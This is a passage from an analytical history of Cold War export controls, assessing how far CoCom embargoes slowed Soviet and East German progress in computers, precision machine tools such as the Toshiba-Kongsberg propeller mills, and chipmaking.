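The CIA judged with "reasonable confidence" that the lack of fast computers had cancelled, delayed or weakened some Soviet military systems, including missile defence. Soviet scientists complained that the shortage also held back research in physics and chemistry. The problem evidently persisted, since Mikhail Gorbachev called supercomputers a top priority in April 1987, according to *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*.

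Galeev and Sastry include supercomputers among the machines smuggled during the embargo. But they also call the VAX, a much smaller computer, a supercomputer, so their list is weak evidence against the CIA's account.

One or two Cray supercomputers would have been valuable to a Soviet weapons laboratory, and so small an order might have been expected to get past the embargo. The small number of sellers probably helped to prevent this. In the late 1960s the best mainframes from Britain's ICL were comparable to IBM's, but by the early 1990s the United States and Japan were negotiating the supercomputer rules between themselves and only consulting the Europeans. Cray also delivered only about seven machines a year between 1976 and 1984, so it knew who its customers were. The embargo can explain why the Soviet Union did not import supercomputers, but the Soviet failure to build an equivalent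 owed at least as much to poor chips.

### Minicomputers, the VAX and the personal computer

The Soviet bloc copied minicomputers faster than mainframes. Its SM series began in the 1970s with two models based on a Hewlett-Packard design and two based on the PDP-11, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The PDP-11 copies ran DEC's software unmodified, and factories in six East European countries and Cuba also made versions. The CIA put the lag at four to six years, measured by date of first installation.

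The Soviet Union lagged far behind in quantity. In 1979 a Soviet official admitted to problems with yield and reliability on the SM production line, and hoped to reach 1,000 machines a year by 1982. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union could therefore equip its favoured users, but most of its factories and offices had to wait. The CIA drew the same distinction for Soviet computing as a whole.

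DEC's next range, the VAX, came out in 1978. It handled data in units of 32 bits rather than 16, which suited it to larger engineering problems. CIA analysts expected the first Soviet equivalent by the end of 1985, about seven years later. They thought the VAX 11/750, whose processor took up four circuit boards, would be an easier first model to copy than the original 11/780, whose processor needed 23.

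The bloc also tried to obtain Western computers. Galeev and Sastry count the VAX diversion of 1983 among the major evasions of the period, and write that it and an earlier semiconductor smuggling case directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. They don't say how many computers were diverted or give dates for the weapons, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even a few smuggled VAXes could have helped, as working tools for a design office or as models for a Soviet copy.

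The United States had already started to tighten enforcement with Operation Exodus, a customs campaign against technology smuggling that began in October 1981 and had 300 full-time agents by 1983. Officials concluded that goods sold to Western Europe were reaching the bloc, and contemporary reports pointed to neutral Sweden, Switzerland and Austria. According to Jensen-Eriksen, American officials warned Austria in 1984 that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it controlled re-exports, and when Finland tried to buy night sights for its anti-tank missiles, the Pentagon linked the sale to Finnish re-exports of technology.

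The threats led Austria and Sweden to tighten their controls and Finland to change its customs rules. Under a 1985 American law, neutral countries with controls comparable to CoCom's could get much easier access to American technology. Large Finnish companies had their own reason to cooperate, since their links with the West were worth more than a quick illegal sale. Smaller companies had less to lose, and the Finnish security police found several that sold embargoed goods.

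By then CoCom was giving up its controls on the simplest machines. Under an agreement its members reached in July 1984, companies could sell most personal computers freely to the Soviet bloc. This was less strict than the Reagan administration had wanted, but a control on a mass-market product would have been very hard to enforce. The US National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) notes that the most advanced technologies were becoming mainstream within a few years.

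The decision was close to an experiment, because it largely ended the embargo on personal computers while the Soviet economy changed little. The shortage continued. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), the main part of the Soviet campaign to teach people to use computers was not due to start until 1991. Experts at a 1986 conference, reported in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), expected few home computers before the early 1990s. They blamed an economic system that did not reward people for developing or using the technology. Soviet officials also feared that computers would loosen their control over information. A shortage of foreign currency may have contributed too, which makes the experiment imperfect, but it suggests that the embargo was not the main reason Soviet citizens lacked personal computers.

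### How the rules for China wore down

China wanted many of the same computers from the same companies but faced stricter controls. In November 1968 the American delegation told CoCom that no computers on the control list should go to China. The following year, members introduced a new "China differential", which withheld 42 kinds of product from China while simplifying their sale to the Soviet Union. By March 1975 they had dropped 41 of the 42, leaving only computers.

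Gong, who worked in Japanese, American, British and Chinese archives, attributes much of this to rivalry among the allies. Britain, France and Japan were all promoting their own computer industries and needed customers. One Japanese company suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take computers to China as souvenirs in 1972, but CoCom's rules prevented it. The State Department concluded that year that the differential hurt American companies most, because the embargo covered their advanced products while less advanced competitors could sell theirs. In March 1974 Nixon ended the separate American restrictions on computers that treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union.

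Rivalry between CoCom members could also slow a sale. In July 1978 the United States approved an IBM 370/138 for a factory in Shenyang and asked CoCom to agree. Japan did not oppose the sale itself, but argued that the request was Japan's to make because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM's Japanese subsidiary assembled the machine. West Germany sided with Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan applied, and CoCom approved the same computer. IBM shipped it in March 1980, twenty months after the American approval.

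Commercial competition steadily eroded the embargo, but the biggest change had a strategic cause. In 1979 the Carter administration abandoned détente with the Soviet Union and began to favour China, and in October the Pentagon rewrote its guidelines to treat the two differently. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December, other CoCom members accepted the "China tilt". Computers rose from 22% of American export licences for China in 1979 to 41% in 1981. In 1982 Japan and the United States approved exports to China of the Hitachi M-180 and the IBM 3033, both powerful enough to help with nuclear weapons work.

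Western companies also wanted Soviet orders in those years, yet controls on the Soviet Union tightened. Competition between suppliers can weaken an embargo, but how much depends heavily on whether their governments still see the buyer as a threat.

### Disks, software and upkeep

Besides a processor, a computer needs software, people to repair it, and tape and disk drives to store data. The bloc's record in these areas was very uneven.

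Storage was the bloc's weakest area. CIA analysts put the Soviet Union about ten years behind in high-performance magnetic disks. The bloc's best tape drives in the mid-1980s matched equipment IBM had released in 1966, a gap of 18 years. Western engineers believed computers running above about 5 million operations a second would perform much worse without better disks, and the CIA thought poor storage was already slowing work on the Elbrus. A Soviet user who already had a fast processor may have gained more from a good disk drive than from another processor.

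The embargo did little to keep software from the bloc. A team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, but a novice could duplicate a program as soon as one copy arrived. By 1984 the bloc seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. Soviet programmers were still five to ten years behind in writing large systems, partly because they had poor tools and low pay. Importing finished programs did not teach them to write new ones, which fits the Bucy task force's distinction between products and know-how.

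Maintenance was also poor, but the embargo was not the obvious cause. Soviet users faced poor installation, late repairs and manufacturers who ignored feedback, all failings of Soviet suppliers servicing Soviet machines. The bloc's copies of IBM and DEC computers did not need those companies' support to keep running.

A Japanese-built factory in Armenia is the best evidence on how well the Soviet Union could absorb imported technology. The Soviet Union bought a complete plant to make plated-wire memory, an expensive kind of computer memory that resists radiation and keeps its contents when the power fails. Turnkey factories like this one were at the top of the Bucy task force's ranking of technology transfers. The deal included enough documentation to build duplicates, and the Japanese handed over the finished plant in Yerevan in December 1976. It was rated at 120 million bits a year, but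 in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

### The scorecards

These ratings are for the Soviet bloc. They describe mainframes in the late 1960s, supercomputers in 1976 and small computers in the 1970s, except where the table notes a later change.

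| | Mainframes | Supercomputers | Minicomputers and personal computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | Medium | High | Medium; low for personal computers by 1984 |
| Concentration | Medium | High | Low |
| Service dependence | Low | Medium, on thin evidence | Low |
| Absorption | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Volume | High | Low | High |
| Later | 7–8 years | At least 9 years without one | 4–6 years; about 7 for the VAX class |
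| Fewer | Yes, by a wide margin | None | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Worse | Yes | Much slower Soviet substitutes | Less reliable |
| Dearer | Yes, for the performance | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effect of the control itself | Probably a minority of the lag | No imports from 1976 to at least 1985 | Small; mostly over for personal computers in 1984 |
| Confidence | Medium on the lag, low on the control's share | Medium | Medium on the lag, low on the control's share |

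Supercomputers fit the theory best. They were new, few companies made them, and the embargo held even though the Soviet Union needed only a handful. Tape drives fit it worst, because in 1984 the bloc still had not moved beyond equipment that IBM had released in 1966. That technology was no longer new, so immaturity can't explain the lag, but weak Soviet manufacturing probably can. Computers provide little evidence about service dependence, because the bloc mostly ran copies that it had to maintain itself.

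## Machine tools: bearing grinders and submarine propellers

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal, such as a lathe, a drill or a grinder. The Soviet Union had more of them than any other country. In the early 1970s its stock of metal-cutting tools was about a third larger than the American one, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). But Soviet industry was short of specialised, very precise machines, and two of the most disputed sales of the Cold War supplied them. An American company sold grinders for tiny ball bearings under a licence, and a Japanese and a Norwegian company used false papers to sell milling machines for ship propellers.

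### What Soviet industry bought abroad

More than 60% of Soviet machine tools came from mass production lines whose designs had barely changed in years, while American makers built most of theirs for particular customers. A Soviet factory that needed a special machine often had to design and build its own, and it had no reason to share the design. Ordinary Soviet lathes and drills were similar to Western ones, though the Western models often ran faster, cut more accurately or lasted longer.

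The Soviet Union lagged furthest in numerical control, where a coded program guides the cutting tool, because its electronics were too weak to keep up in the 1960s. In 1968 two ministries decided to increase production, and output rose from 200 numerically controlled machines that year to about 2,500 in 1971, more than the United States made. Japanese, French and West German companies helped under agreements signed from 1968 onwards. The comparison with America slightly overstates Soviet progress, because American production must have fallen by 1971. The 200 Soviet machines of 1968 equalled about 7% of American production, which implies an American output of nearly 2,900 that year.

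The Office of Technology Assessment saw no sign that Soviet engineers had improved on computer control, the most advanced way of controlling machine tools. Despite long effort, they had also had great difficulty copying Western gear-cutting and grinding technology. The office ranked machine tools, chemicals and motor vehicles as the Soviet industries that depended most on the West. For the car factory that Fiat helped build at Tolyatti, the Soviet Union bought about $550 million of Western equipment, mostly machine tools, and some 2,500 Western technicians helped install it and start production. The Soviet Union renewed Fiat's contract in 1970 and 1975, apparently because its own engineers had not advanced the technology.

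Some Western machines reached the Soviet Union without CoCom's knowledge. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how an American company, Cyril Bath, applied in 1976 to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused because the presses might help Soviet aircraft factories, then changed its mind because a French company could supply them. CoCom rejected the request, since France had never admitted to selling comparable machines. Investigators found that French exporters had shipped them without asking the committee.

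### The Bryant grinders

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn smoothly by rolling balls between two steel rings, or races. The maker hardens the rings with heat and then grinds them to their final size, so the grinder largely determines how accurate the bearing is. Inertial guidance systems, which steer a missile by measuring its own motion, need some of the most accurate bearings, because a rough bearing makes the gyroscope drift and the missile miss. These bearings have tolerances as fine as the thickness of a fingerprint, according to Invention & Technology's *Small Wonder*.

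The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company, an American toolmaker, made machines that could grind miniature bearings to this standard in large numbers. The strong version of the claim about them, in a passage quoted on the blog WeaponsMan, is that the United States refused to sell the technology in the early 1960s, Bryant sold the grinders in 1972, and the Soviets were "then able to MIRV their missiles and increase their accuracy". (A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads that can hit separate targets.) Antony Sutton's *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy* also connects American bearings with Soviet missile guidance.

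Some evidence supports this. Soviet buyers still wanted the American machines about ten years after the refusal, which suggests they had neither built an equal nor found one elsewhere. The Soviets also had trouble copying grinding technology, and the grinder looks like what the Bucy report called keystone equipment.

The claim about multiple warheads is much weaker. The Soviet Union began flight-testing missiles with MIRVs in 1973. For the grinders to have made that possible, Soviet factories would have had to receive and install them, make the bearings, build gyroscopes with those bearings and fit the gyroscopes into missiles, all within about a year. Better bearings could have improved the accuracy of later missiles, but the only evidence in the quoted passage is the order of events.

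The obstacle was mass production, and a country that can't grind good bearings reliably can still grind a great many and keep the best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 missiles need 50 precision bearings each, or 50,000 in all. If one bearing in 100 from an ordinary machine passes inspection, factories must make 5 million to get enough, which is wasteful but possible for a state that gives missiles priority. If only one in 10,000 passes, they must make 500 million, and the special grinder becomes nearly indispensable. The military value of the Bryant machines therefore depends on the Soviet pass rate, which the people who make the strong claim don't give.

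The US government appears to have weighed the military risk of the sale before approving it. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) covers 1972 licences for sophisticated bearing-making equipment that went to various places in the Soviet Union. It does not name the company, but the year and product match Bryant. In seven of the eight cases GAO examined, officials had recognised and debated the military risk, and often reduced it, before approving the export. The exception involved anti-submarine technology, so the bearing licences were evidently among the seven. Officials can debate a risk and still misjudge it, so this is evidence only about procedure. GAO also warned that some of the cases were ten years old and that it had to rely on imperfect memories.

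The refusal kept the Soviet Union from getting American grinders for about a decade, and probably made good guidance bearings scarcer or more expensive during that time. No one knows how much accuracy Soviet missiles lost as a result.

### The propeller machines

A submarine's propeller is one of its main sources of noise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explains that the hull and fins leave an uneven wake, and each blade makes a sound as it passes through. Blades can also disturb the water pressure enough to form noisy bubbles. Designers can reduce the noise with complicated curved blades, but only if the factory reproduces the shape very precisely. That takes a milling machine that can move the cutting tool and the workpiece in many directions at once. Engineers call each independent movement an axis, and CoCom's rules barred selling the Soviet bloc machines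 with three or more axes.

The Soviet navy learned from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the KGB, how easily the Americans could track its submarines. In early 1980 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Toshiba Machine included its usual exporter, C. Itoh, to avoid suspicion. It also brought in Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company that made the computerised controllers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) is the main source for the details of the two sales.

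| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Machines | Four MBP-110 milling machines, nine axes | Four MF-series milling machines, five axes |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Described to officials as | A simpler model, the TDP 70/110, for an electricity utility in Leningrad | Drilling machines |
| In use | Two installed by December 1983, the others later | All by late 1984 |

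Each nine-axis machine weighed more than 220 tonnes, stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which alone decided on export licences, that the machine had two axes. The model named in the application was not in the company's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned the application or noticed that a different machine had left the country. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for less advanced equipment, and labelled them as spare parts.

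The two companies had altered the machines to a lower standard before shipping them. Kongsberg employees then restored their full capability at the factory in Leningrad, according to an investigation that Toshiba commissioned, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. Kongsberg also supplied software for designing and making propellers. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. The contracts included five years of service and spare parts. An interpreter for Toshiba Machine's technicians later said that Soviet technicians watched the work each day and repeated it nearby at night.

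### Discovery and punishment

Japanese officials said a Wako Koeki manager had reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985 after failing to get money for his silence, while Pentagon officials said they had discovered it from a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer, gives the American chronology. The United States raised the matter with Tokyo in 1986, and Japan denied the sale twice, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 American officials presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan admitted the violation only after the story had reached the American press. Toshiba Machine's staff had meanwhile destroyed documents and lied to the ministry.

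Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, including parts and servicing, and stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and ended all support for equipment already delivered. The U.S. Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba for up to five years. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions, and lobbyists for Toshiba argued that the parent company had known nothing. Congressional negotiators settled on a three-year ban on government purchases from Toshiba and a three-year import ban on Toshiba Machine alone, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988). Congress passed the trade bill containing sanctions in August 1988.

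The two governments cut off support more than three years after the first machines were installed. The makers' help had been essential at the start, because without Kongsberg's staff the Soviet buyers would have had much less capable machines. It still had some value later. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software after the original delivery. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. Governments now try to use buyers' dependence on service to control chipmaking tools, but they can do this only if they know where the machines are.

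### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter. One told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Toshiba*, that the submarines became quiet "only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Japanese critics disagreed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, the defence writer Hideo Aoki said the improvement began around 1980, before the first export. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest classes, Sierra and Akula. Soviet shipyards had launched submarines of both classes by mid-1984, and the interpreter dated the machines' final tests to that autumn. Polmar also listed other causes of the quieting, including vibration-absorbing mountings and quieter reactor coolant pumps.

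The launch dates rule out the machines as the cause of quieter hulls and engines, because a navy has to design most silencing features other than the propeller into the boat. The machines could still have led to better propellers later, since a navy can put a new propeller on an existing submarine.

Other evidence favours the sceptics. American officials came to believe that the Soviets used the smaller five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the more famous nine-axis sale had little to do with submarines. The five-axis machines were not all working until late 1984. Soviet designers had also been trying to make submarines quieter for some time. The National Interest's *The Victor III Class Submarine* describes an earlier class that they designed to close the noise gap, partly with information from Walker's spy ring.

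Toshiba's employees reported seeing machines from the French company Forest Line in the Soviet Union in 1983, including one cutting a "very twisted propeller". Toshiba published this while fighting an import ban, so it had a strong motive to spread the blame. American officials replied that the French machines can't have been good enough to quiet the submarines, but their argument assumes that the submarines became quiet only after 1983, which is the point in dispute.

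The most likely conclusion, close to Polmar's, is that the Soviet Union began quieting its submarines without Toshiba's machines, but the machines let it make good propellers faster and more cheaply, and perhaps better ones than before.

### The $30 billion figure

The most often quoted damage estimate, $30 billion, has more than one origin. An anonymous Pentagon source in Tokyo said a secret intelligence assessment had estimated that regaining the American lead would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years, and that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported a different calculation by a congressman, who told Japan's trade minister that the US Navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each. Other claims ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

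These sums measure the cost of countering a quieter Soviet fleet, whatever had made it quieter. They also include spending that might have happened anyway, since the navy had already spent more than $1.4 billion designing its next attack submarine, the Seawolf. The sources were not neutral either. The CIA officer wrote that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked intelligence on the case to argue for much more money for submarines and anti-submarine technology.

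Yet the sale could have been a very bad deal for the West even if the $30 billion figure was far off. If the machines accounted for only 1% of it, the cost to the West was $300 million, more than ten times the $28.1 million that the Soviet Union paid for all eight.

### Why so small a leak was enough

The Naval Institute noted in 1987 that the Soviet Union didn't need to copy these machines to benefit from them, because one or two could make enough propellers to matter. The general Soviet weakness at copying Western machine tools therefore didn't protect the West. That weakness mattered more in computing, where an industry needed thousands of machines and the ability to make more.

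Cray supercomputers were also useful in very small numbers, and the embargo on them held. The difference was probably the suppliers and the governments that policed them. Cray was one American company with few customers, whereas companies in several CoCom countries could help a Soviet shipyard. According to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023), Kongsberg had been working with French, German, Italian and British toolmakers on sales of potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets since the early 1970s, and the investigations that followed uncovered more offences. Japan had 34 people checking exports against CoCom's rules, while the US Commerce Department had more than 500 export monitors.

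Almost four years passed between the first Soviet approach and the installation of the first machines. Building and installing 220-tonne machines must have taken some of that time even without an embargo, so the embargo may have gained the West very little time after 1980.

### The scorecards

The ratings for the grinders apply to the early 1960s, when the United States first refused to sell them, and those for the propeller machines to 1980.

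| | Bryant grinders | Propeller milling machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | Medium | Medium |
| Concentration | Probably high, on thin evidence | Medium, with weak enforcement |
| Service dependence | Unknown | High during installation, uncertain later |
| Absorption | Medium: usable, but hard to copy | Medium: usable, but hard to copy |
| Volume | Low or medium, for several sites | Low: eight machines |
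| Later | About ten years | At most four years after the first approach |
| Fewer | No American machines until 1972 | No lasting shortage known |
| Worse | Probably, until 1972 | Probably, until 1983–84 |
| Dearer | Probably, for the finished bearings | Unknown |
| Effect of the control itself | A decade without the machine; effect on missiles unproven | Small after 1980, and over by 1984 |
| Confidence | Medium on the delay, low on the missiles | High on the sale, low on its share of the quieting |

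## Microelectronics: Soviet and East German attempts to build a chip industry

Poor chips held back Soviet supercomputers and machine tool controls. By the 1970s, computers, factory controls and guided weapons were coming to depend on chips. The Soviet bloc smuggled in some finished chips, but it needed tens of millions a year, so it had to make most of them itself. That required designs, machines and people who knew how to run the machines.

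### Zelenograd and the order to copy

Zelenograd, the centre of the Soviet chip industry, is a planned town on the edge of Moscow. The Soviet government founded it in 1958 and dedicated it to microelectronics in the early 1960s. Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, helped bring this about. Both had worked at the US Army's Signal Corps laboratories and belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. They vanished during the Rosenberg case and took the names Joseph Berg and Filipp Staros in the Soviet Union, where they pressed Nikita Khrushchev to build a national centre for microelectronics. Kuchment (1985) identified them in *The American Connection to Soviet Microelectronics*.

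Soviet officials ordered the chip industry to copy American designs early on. The government set up a state committee for electronics in 1961 and made it a ministry in 1965, with Alexander Shokin as minister until 1985. In the best-known story about him, a Soviet engineer brought a Texas Instruments chip home from a year of study in the United States, and Shokin gave him three months to make an exact copy. The Soviet leadership reasoned similarly when it chose to copy IBM's mainframes in 1967. Copying an American product also gave the factories a fixed target, which suited a planned economy.

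### Why the copier stays behind

Copying set a minimum lag for chips, as it had for the Ryad mainframes. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production. They were also weak at volume production, where the United States stayed at least three to four years ahead.

A three-year lag was harder to tolerate in memory chips than in some other industries because a new generation appeared roughly every three years. Each generation stored four times as much as the one before, going from 64 kilobits (64K) to 256K to one megabit. A producer that needed three years to copy a chip therefore reached pilot production just as the leaders started selling the next generation, and repeating the process equally well did not narrow the gap. In 1987 Soviet factories were still struggling with low yields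 (the share of chips that work) on 64K memory and had only begun series production of 256K, while Japanese companies were already selling one-megabit chips.

The lag was expensive too. The CIA noted that the price of a bit of chip memory had fallen by a factor of 1,000 in 15 years, or by half about every 18 months. At that rate, a factory that matches a product three years late is making something whose price per bit has dropped by three-quarters. After eight years, the price is about one-fortieth of the original. The bloc's copies of IBM mainframes became obsolete more slowly because they could run a large stock of existing software.

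Better spying could not help much. A stolen design shortens the wait for the original, but the factory still has to learn to make the chip, and that depends heavily on what it learned making the last generation. The historian Jonathan Zatlin makes this point about East Germany in *Out of Sight* (2008), arguing that a factory had to master one level of technology before it could go on to the next. The CIA thought copying also left Soviet engineers less able to improve their own processes and circuits.

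Soviet weapon designers partly made up for the lag by using new chips that were still in prototype production, whereas American designers usually waited for full production. A missile programme needs few chips and can discard most of a batch, so the lag was probably smaller in weapons than in industry.

### What the factories were making in the early 1970s

The CIA estimated in *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) that the Soviet Union made 45 million monolithic chips in 1972, with all the components on one piece of silicon, and 40 million hybrids, which combine separate components on a small base. Eastern Europe added perhaps two or three million of each. Most of the monolithic chips were simple, and most of the hybrids resembled a type that American companies had used in the early 1960s. The bloc was moving quickly from germanium, an older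 material, to silicon, but most of its semiconductor output was probably still germanium.

The CIA concluded that only a fraction of the 85 million chips were usable, because the Soviet Union seemed to need far fewer. It thought that civilian users, mainly computer makers, could have absorbed at most 8 million. It also believed that few Soviet weapons yet used chips, having found transistors and even vacuum tubes in fairly new military electronics. This inference would fail if the armed forces were using more chips than the agency knew about. But it fits what the CIA had heard from the computer factories, where workers had to strip three Ryad R-20 computers for parts to get one working properly.

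Poor production equipment was a large part of the trouble. Some East German diffusion furnaces, which bake impurities into silicon to give it the right electrical properties, worked so badly that their operators shut them down. East German mask aligners, which position the pattern for each layer of the chip, were a main cause of low yields. East Germany claimed to make relatively advanced production machinery, but it was trying to buy many of the same items in the West.

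Test equipment, which checks whether a finished chip works, was worse. The bloc's own testers were simple, hand-operated copies of Western machines and could only pass or fail a chip. Hungary built three or four for its production lines, but none of them worked. Much of the bloc's testing capacity consisted of Western machines it had acquired illegally.

Poland was the exception. It had bought a complete production line from France, and the CIA expected it to have the most modern chip industry in Eastern Europe. In 1974 it was only beginning to produce chips in small quantities.

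### Buying and diverting the machines

Soviet buyers therefore sought Western machinery. By January 1976 they had done enough for the CIA to devote a report to the effort, *USSR Seeks to Build Advanced Semiconductor Industry* (1976), whose full title identifies the Western machines as embargoed.

The Soviet Union and East Germany bought what chip technology they could legally and obtained more illegally. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes dummy companies in the West that ordered chipmaking equipment and shipped it from country to country to hide its destination, sometimes with the knowledge of people at the supplier. Some of those companies belonged to East European intelligence services. According to a public version of the CIA study in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security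 Issues* (1982), a former officer of one service described how it approached American chip companies through their West European affiliates.

Werner Bruchhausen, a West German electronics engineer, ran the best-known private smuggling network. Companies in California bought semiconductor technology for him, and he sent it on to the Soviet Union through West Germany and Austria. American prosecutors indicted him and three associates in August 1981. In 1987 a judge in California sentenced him to 15 years in prison for illegally exporting more than $6 million worth of equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. The equipment included computer testing systems, which the bloc found hard to make.

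In a statement reproduced on the research site *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, one of the dealers describes handling an order from Bulgaria. In June 1978 he received an enquiry for American etching machines and for bonding machines, which fix a chip into its package and wire it up. Bulgaria placed a firm order in September, and he passed it through a trading company to Anatoli Maluta, Bruchhausen's man at a California company called CTC. The dealer had also looked into selling components to Eastern Europe but found them too cheap to be worth selling. When the trading company's managers wanted to stop selling to the Soviet Union, a colleague set up another company to take over that business. A participant in a smuggling case has reasons to slant his account, though nothing in these details obviously flatters him.

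American enforcement was weak during this period. On the first day of the U.S. Senate hearings *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), Senator Sam Nunn, whose staff had investigated for 15 months, told the subcommittee of evidence that successive administrations had given export controls too little attention and money.

A 1985 American government report, based partly on captured Soviet records, counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that had reached the Soviet Union since the early 1970s. The true number could be higher. The National Academies warned that the few cases investigators had uncovered were limited evidence about the whole trade.

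### What ran, and what was missing

In 1982 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had obtained complete industrial processes and equipment that could meet "practically all military requirements", and that these had helped it build a military chip industry in a short time. Five years later the agency still considered the industry a major one with plenty of factory floor space, and counted more than 25 types of Soviet microprocessor. But yields and quality were far below Western levels. By one estimate the CIA cited, the same floor space would have produced more than ten times as much with American processes and equipment.

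Small differences in skill can produce a gap of that size. A factory makes a chip in a long series of steps, and a fault at any one of them can ruin it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip takes 100 steps:

- if each step succeeds 99% of the time, 0.99^100, or 37%, of the chips work;
- if each step succeeds 97% of the time, 0.97^100, or just under 5%, of the chips work.

Two factories with identical machines could differ by this much. Engineers at the better one know the right temperatures and timings, keep the air and chemicals cleaner, and notice sooner when a process has drifted. They learn most of this by running a production line, finding out which step is failing and correcting it, so a country can't get that experience by smuggling in a furnace.

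The shortage of testers therefore let bad chips through to the computer factories and made it harder to discover why they were bad. The lack of good chips in turn made testers harder to build, because modern instruments contain modern chips. In the late 1970s the CIA's *USSR*, a study of electronic instruments, put Soviet products about ten years behind Western ones, mainly because they lacked good semiconductors.

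Ordinary supplies and services were poor as well. Materials often reached Soviet factories late, were of low quality or did not quite match the order. Output quotas gave managers little reason to stop the line for a month to raise the yield. When diverted equipment broke down, Soviet engineers could hardly call the maker, which did not officially know where the machine was. Some machines probably stood idle for lack of parts, but there is no count of them.

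### How many years behind

The CIA published or circulated several estimates of the gap, and they measure different things.

| Date | Estimated Soviet lag | Main causes, according to the CIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | No significant gain on the American lead; no figure in years | Poor equipment and quality |
| 1985 | At least 3 years in computer memory devices | Mostly domestic |
| 1986 | 8 to 9 years in semiconductors | Production and management; export controls "possibly" |
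| 1987 | At least 3 to 4 years in series production | Export controls and trouble absorbing technology |

The 1986 figure comes from *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article by Merton, an American diplomat. Merton reports that the agency believed imports of Western technology had narrowed the gap. The 1987 figures are minimums because they describe how soon Soviet factories could produce an equivalent of a particular American chip, and an industry can do that for a few favoured products while most of its output is much older. Eight to nine years is a better guide to the industry as a whole.

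None of these estimates attributes a specific number of years to the embargo, and the closest they come to a verdict is the word "possibly." They also warrant some caution. A CIA economist whom Merton cites recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about export controls, believing that the United States too often acted without its allies and that the Soviet Union usually found substitutes. Analysts who held that view might have been slow to recognize an effective embargo.

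The embargo did block the sale of a complete Western-built factory, which could have mattered a lot. In November 1985 the CIA reported that the Soviet leadership's preferred way of getting personal computers was to have a Western company build such a factory. CoCom's rules were a major obstacle, because the sale would have included restricted machinery for making fast microprocessors. A few months earlier the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind through the 1980s, but listed turnkey factories and detailed production know-how among the things that might change that forecast. Unlike a diverted etching machine, a turnkey factory comes with a working process and people to teach it. There is little sign that the Soviet Union got one for advanced chips.

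### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany's leaders decided in the late 1970s that microelectronics would revive their factories' flagging productivity, and in 1983 they committed to heavy spending on it. The programme eventually cost 14 billion West German marks (DM). Because the country was deep in debt to the West and could not buy the technology openly, the party gave much of the job of obtaining it to the Stasi, the secret police, which also ran foreign espionage.

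Zatlin follows the programme through the Stasi's files on Gerhardt Ronneberger, who ran the state's electronics trading company. Ronneberger mislabelled a computer-aided design system and hid it in an overlong bill of lading. He used a false bill of sale to bring in polished silicon wafers, because East Germany was short even of this basic material. Embargoed goods cost him 30% to 80% more than the going rate.

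The Stasi made Ronneberger's work harder. When the West German authorities arrested one of his main suppliers, he found a replacement who delivered the goods that were hardest to get, quickly and without trouble. Ronneberger's case officer took this as a sign that the new supplier worked for Western intelligence. The Stasi spent twelve months setting traps for the supplier and found nothing. It treated the lack of evidence as suspicious and forbade Ronneberger to deal with him.

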